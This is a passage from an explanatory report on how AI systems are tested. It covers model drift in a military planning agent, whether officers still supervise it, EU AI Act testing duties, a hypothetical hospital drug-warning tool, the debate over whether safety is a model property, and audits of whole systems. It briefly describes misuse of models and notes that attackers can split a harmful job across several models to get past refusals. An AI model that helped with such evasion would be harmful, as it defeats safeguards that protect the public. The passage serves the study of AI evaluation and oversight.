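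To detect such a change, the operator could keep a frozen copy of the system that testers approved, and periodically run the copy and the current system on the same sample of real inputs. The operator would first need to know how often two runs of the frozen copy disagree. Suppose those two runs recommend different options for 10% of inputs. If the frozen copy and the current system disagree on 24 of 200 inputs, or 12%, the difference could easily be noise. If they disagree on 50, or 25%, the system has almost certainly changed. The change might be an improvement, so somebody would still have to examine the cases where they disagree. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how large a change should trigger a new approval.

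Their evidence is limited too. They reviewed public documents, so they may have missed secret military tests that already deal with some of these problems. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, without testing a military system. Many of the remedies come from other fields or from recent papers, and nobody has tried them under military conditions.

They also left one of their four groups, supervisability, largely unassessed. To study it, researchers would need to run experiments with people and learn how much the system's behaviour normally varies before they could judge whether officers trust it too much. This is a large gap, because the Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. A high approval rate can't show whether they are, because officers might approve 99% of the options they see either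 because the options are excellent or because they have stopped checking.

Richard and colleagues suggest recording when officers reject a recommendation and why. Testers could also plant flawed options in an exercise and count how many the officers catch. As with the errors planted at the pharmacy, the flaws would have to be as hard to spot as the agents' real mistakes, such as three plausible plans with conflicting timetables.

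## The EU AI Act and the dispute over testing models or systems

The Pentagon decides for itself how to test Agent Network. Companies that sell AI for civilian use in the European Union have less freedom, because the AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out who has to test what. It gives the makers of powerful models one set of duties and the makers of products that use them another. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about safety from testing a model by itself, and therefore about how much the model makers' duties can achieve.

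The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Maven and Agent Network would be exempt even if a European army bought them. A general-purpose model inside such a system would still fall under the Act if its developer also sold it to civilians in the EU, but the Act wouldn't require anyone to test the military system as a whole.

### Duties for models and duties for systems

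A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming. It also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from the model's use, so a good benchmark score isn't enough to comply.

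A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the Act. Developers who follow it test a model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with the kinds of tools that customers will connect to it. The code has limited legal force, and following it doesn't automatically count as complying with the Act.

High-risk AI systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring. The provider of the complete system has to test it for its intended purpose before selling it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The oversight rules explicitly mention automation bias. The organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) has to assign competent people to oversee it and has to monitor how it works.

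| Who | Main duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Give documentation to companies that build on the model | August 2025 |
| Provider of one of the most capable models | Evaluate the model as well | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test the complete system | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Supplier of a model for a high-risk system | Agree in writing on information and access for the system's provider | The same |
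| Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversee and monitor it | The same |

The last three duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As a result, the Act's duty to test high-risk systems starts more than two years after its duty to evaluate models, or three years after for regulated products. Many of those products already have to pass safety tests under other laws. A system already on sale when the new rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

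The 2026 changes also clarify when AI counts as a safety component, which is one way it can be classified as high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A company therefore has to consider the whole product, because the same speech model could be a safety component in a surgical robot but not in a coffee machine. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they calculate how much the risk would rise if a pump failed.

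### A hospital tool from the model to the patient

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a tool that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The tool sends a patient's notes to a general-purpose language model, which lists the drugs the patient takes. The tool then checks the list against a conventional database and shows the doctor any warnings. The tool is a medical device that needs outside certification, so it counts as high-risk under the AI Act. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, AI-enabled medical devices have to satisfy both the Act and the EU's laws on medical devices.

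| | Can see | Can test | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The model's weights and training data | The model's dangerous abilities and medical knowledge | The tool's prompts, the drug database and the patients |
| Toolmaker | The prompts, the database and the tool's logs | The complete tool on old patient records | Why the model misread a note, or how doctors behave after the sale |
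| Hospital | Doctors' decisions and patients' health | Whether warnings change prescriptions and prevent harm | The separate parts inside the tool |

The toolmaker learns about the model from its documentation. Article 53 requires this documentation to give companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, although the developer may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, how it interacts with other software, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include the results of the developer's safety tests.

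Say the model accepts only a limited amount of text, so the toolmaker's software cuts the oldest pages from long records. One patient has taken a blood thinner for eight years, and the only mention of it is on a page the software cut. The model correctly lists every drug in the text it receives, and the database finds no dangerous combination among them. The doctor sees no warning and prescribes a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. Testing the model and the database separately would not have revealed the problem.

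The toolmaker could find this failure by running the complete tool on long records, but might miss it in an average over all records. If 2% of records are too long, and a third of those lose an important drug, the tool fails for this reason in about 0.7% of cases. A test on 500 records would include only about three such failures, too few to change the overall accuracy much. A hospital that admits 30,000 patients a year would have about 200 such failures a year.

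The toolmaker also needs to know how doctors react to the warnings. The 2026 changes let makers of medical devices and some other regulated products test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before they sell it, subject to safeguards and other laws on such tests. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system under a written plan. The European Commission must publish a template for this plan by September 2027.

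If the toolmaker can't explain the tool's mistakes, it may need help from the model's developer. The revised Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the toolmaker needs to comply with the Act. The new text names AI models explicitly, and the European Union has added fines for companies that break this rule. But Article 25 has been postponed and doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the toolmaker gets only the documentation and whatever access it can negotiate.

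Article 25 also covers organisations that turn someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If a hospital adapted an office chatbot to sort emergency patients, it would take on the duties of a provider. The chatbot's original provider would have to share documentation, disclose known failures and give the hospital access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have to test a product whose inner workings it couldn't examine.

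The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise medical devices like this one, so they may have to cooperate to trace a failure through the whole chain. Outside certifiers may not be ready to assess AI. Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify medical devices, complained that little had been done in almost two years to authorise certifiers for this work, and that a one-year extension didn't make up for the delay.

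### The argument that safety isn't a model property

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged the focus on models in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that whether an output causes harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have.

Their clearest example is a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text of the email is ordinary. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model. To be certain that its model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

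They see the same problem with pathogens and propaganda. Most questions from someone trying to make a pathogen would be about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to avoid ever helping such a person. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it pointless to have a red team test whether people can misuse a model, because they always can. They would use red teams to learn which new attacks AI makes possible, and put most defences where attacks arrive, for example by scanning email. They also recommend assessing marginal risk. They want outsiders to lead the red teams, because a developer has little reason to search for dangerous uses that it can't prevent.

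Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that it makes sense to study models where the risk is that people rely too much on wrong answers, for example about law or medicine. They also make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and think developers should train models to refuse to make it.

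In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that building safeguards into the model sometimes makes sense, as does sometimes building them into the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe sees little help in blanket statements that exclude either approach.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. O'Keefe's point is about where to put a safeguard, which is a separate question from where to test it. For example, a developer might put a safeguard in the model by training it not to discuss how to obtain opioids. A test of the model could show that the safeguard works, but only a test of the hospital tool would show whether the training also makes the model leave morphine off a patient's list of drugs.

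EU law now combines safeguards at the model and system levels. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only when such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Lawmakers listed training the model to refuse as one possible safeguard, along with filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

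Narayanan and Kapoor originally named these images as an exception to their rule, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell from a request whether the person pictured has consented. The developer can still train the model to refuse all nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that trade-off worthwhile, but wouldn't say the same of training a model to refuse to write any emails.

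The argument about missing information has weakened in one respect since 2024. An AI agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough information to identify the attack, so training it to refuse could work. But an attacker can split the job between several models, and models that are safe individually can cause harm in combination.

### Why developers test abilities before release

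A model's developer can't foresee every product that customers will build with it, and many of those products don't exist before the model's release. But the developer can find out before release whether the model can do the most dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack. If the developer waited for evidence from finished products, it would learn about these abilities only after people had the model, which would be too late for an open model because nobody can recall it.

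*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this approach with traditional safety engineering. It calls tests of a general-purpose model "upstream" and assessments of a product in its setting "downstream". Its example is a humanoid robot that needs different safeguards in a care home and a factory. Engineers would limit the force the robot can use on frail care home residents, while the most important safeguard in the factory may be a way for maintenance workers to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

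Car engineers sometimes try to analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three advised on such an analysis of an electric motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one at each wheel or some other arrangement, so the engineers had to consider every possibility. McDermid and colleagues found this harder than analysing one actual design. The motor had only a few possible arrangements, whereas a language model could end up in thousands of different products.

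Sometimes testing the model is enough. McDermid and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, in which a developer shows that a model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If the argument holds, nobody needs to examine each setting. But it gets harder to make as models improve, as Anthropic found when it assessed the risk from biological weapons for Claude Opus 4. The developer then has to rely more on safeguards, some of which are outside the model.

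The line between a model and a system is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. A language model does nothing without a prompt, so even a "model test" examines a small system. The same model may fail a maths test if it has to answer immediately but pass if it can use a calculator. Developers can make their tests more realistic by adding tools, as the Code of Practice asks, but they can't include a customer's software that nobody has written yet, or the people who will use it, such as doctors. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* takes the usual view among safety engineers, that safety is "a whole system property" and depends on context.

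### Cascades between components

Testing both the model and the finished product can still leave a gap. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" for the way components' effects build up as each acts on what it receives from the others.

In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. Another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, so the chatbot retrieves a crisis plan, and the language model writes a response suited to a crisis. A passing complaint about stress becomes a formal report to the employer, even though each component may have worked properly.

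A test of the language model alone would probably rate its response as good, because the instructions described a crisis. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not explain it. The company might then replace the language model when it should have changed what the database adds. Neumann and Singh recommend recording how each component changes the information that passes through it, which could let an auditor find the step at which stress became a crisis.

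Neumann and Singh also describe a cascade between organisations, in which the model's developer, the chatbot's maker and the employer each control some components and usually can't see the others. Anthropic was in a similar position when its chief executive didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because the software around the model can stay hidden.

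Neumann and Singh add that components can affect each other in loops, so an auditor may not be able to separate their contributions. They compare this to a blended soup, where nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong.

Their argument is conceptual. They use the chatbot as an illustration and don't measure how often cascades cause harm or test a method for finding cascades. They also acknowledge that publishing safety instructions could help attackers get around them. A company could avoid this by showing the full records only to an auditor.

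### How often audits cover the connections

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits into its surroundings. Of the 4,259 documents they collected, only 58 qualified. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an auditing method without applying an existing one.

The review by Davis and colleagues is better evidence about the quality of published audits that look beyond the model than about how rare such audits are. The 1.4% figure doesn't measure their share of all AI audits, because the 4,259 documents included 1,443 duplicates and the search terms were broad enough to pick up documents about using AI to audit something else. The search was also done in November 2024, mostly in academic databases, so it would have missed newer work and audits that companies kept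 private.

Even among the 58 documents, few checked the connections between components or systems. Davis and colleagues found that about 69% assessed technical performance, but only six assessed compatibility, meaning whether those connections work properly. Five assessed completeness, such as whether a model receives all the data it needs, a check that could have found the missing blood thinner. Four assessed whether it was clear who had authority to make decisions. Some documents also treated a model's performance as the system's. One study claimed to audit AI systems that classify melanomas, a type of skin cancer, but measured only the models' accuracy.

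Davis and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. An evaluator who wants to test a whole system therefore has fewer ready-made measures to choose from. However, a single measure of patients' deaths may be more useful than many benchmarks, and the figures don't show how often evaluators use each measure.

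Limited access is one reason for the gap. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside suppliers. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the auditors could examine. Davis and colleagues criticise the AI Act for leaving companies without adequate means to check the models they build on. They cite the 2024 text, but the revised Article 25 should help makers of high-risk systems once it applies.

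Davis and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where audits of how an aircraft's parts work together date back to the 1960s. They identify three conditions for these audits: the auditors are independent, they follow an established standard, and they test for faults at the level where they arise. If a fault comes from the way two systems interact, auditors have to test those systems together. For the hospital tool, this would mean running the complete tool on long patient records, even if the model and the database had each done well separately.

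Most of the AI audits lacked an independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard. Davis and colleagues consider the third condition met, but that is because they included only audits that looked beyond the model.

Aviation's rules don't always work either. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues blame failures of integration, because Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review and pilots hadn't been trained to counter its errors. Aviation already required integration audits, so the crashes support testing at the right level but also show that requiring it isn't enough.

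Software that depends on an outside AI model is also at risk because the developer can withdraw the model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A hospital that uses a model for drug warnings could prepare by switching it off during an exercise and checking whether doctors notice that the warnings have stopped.
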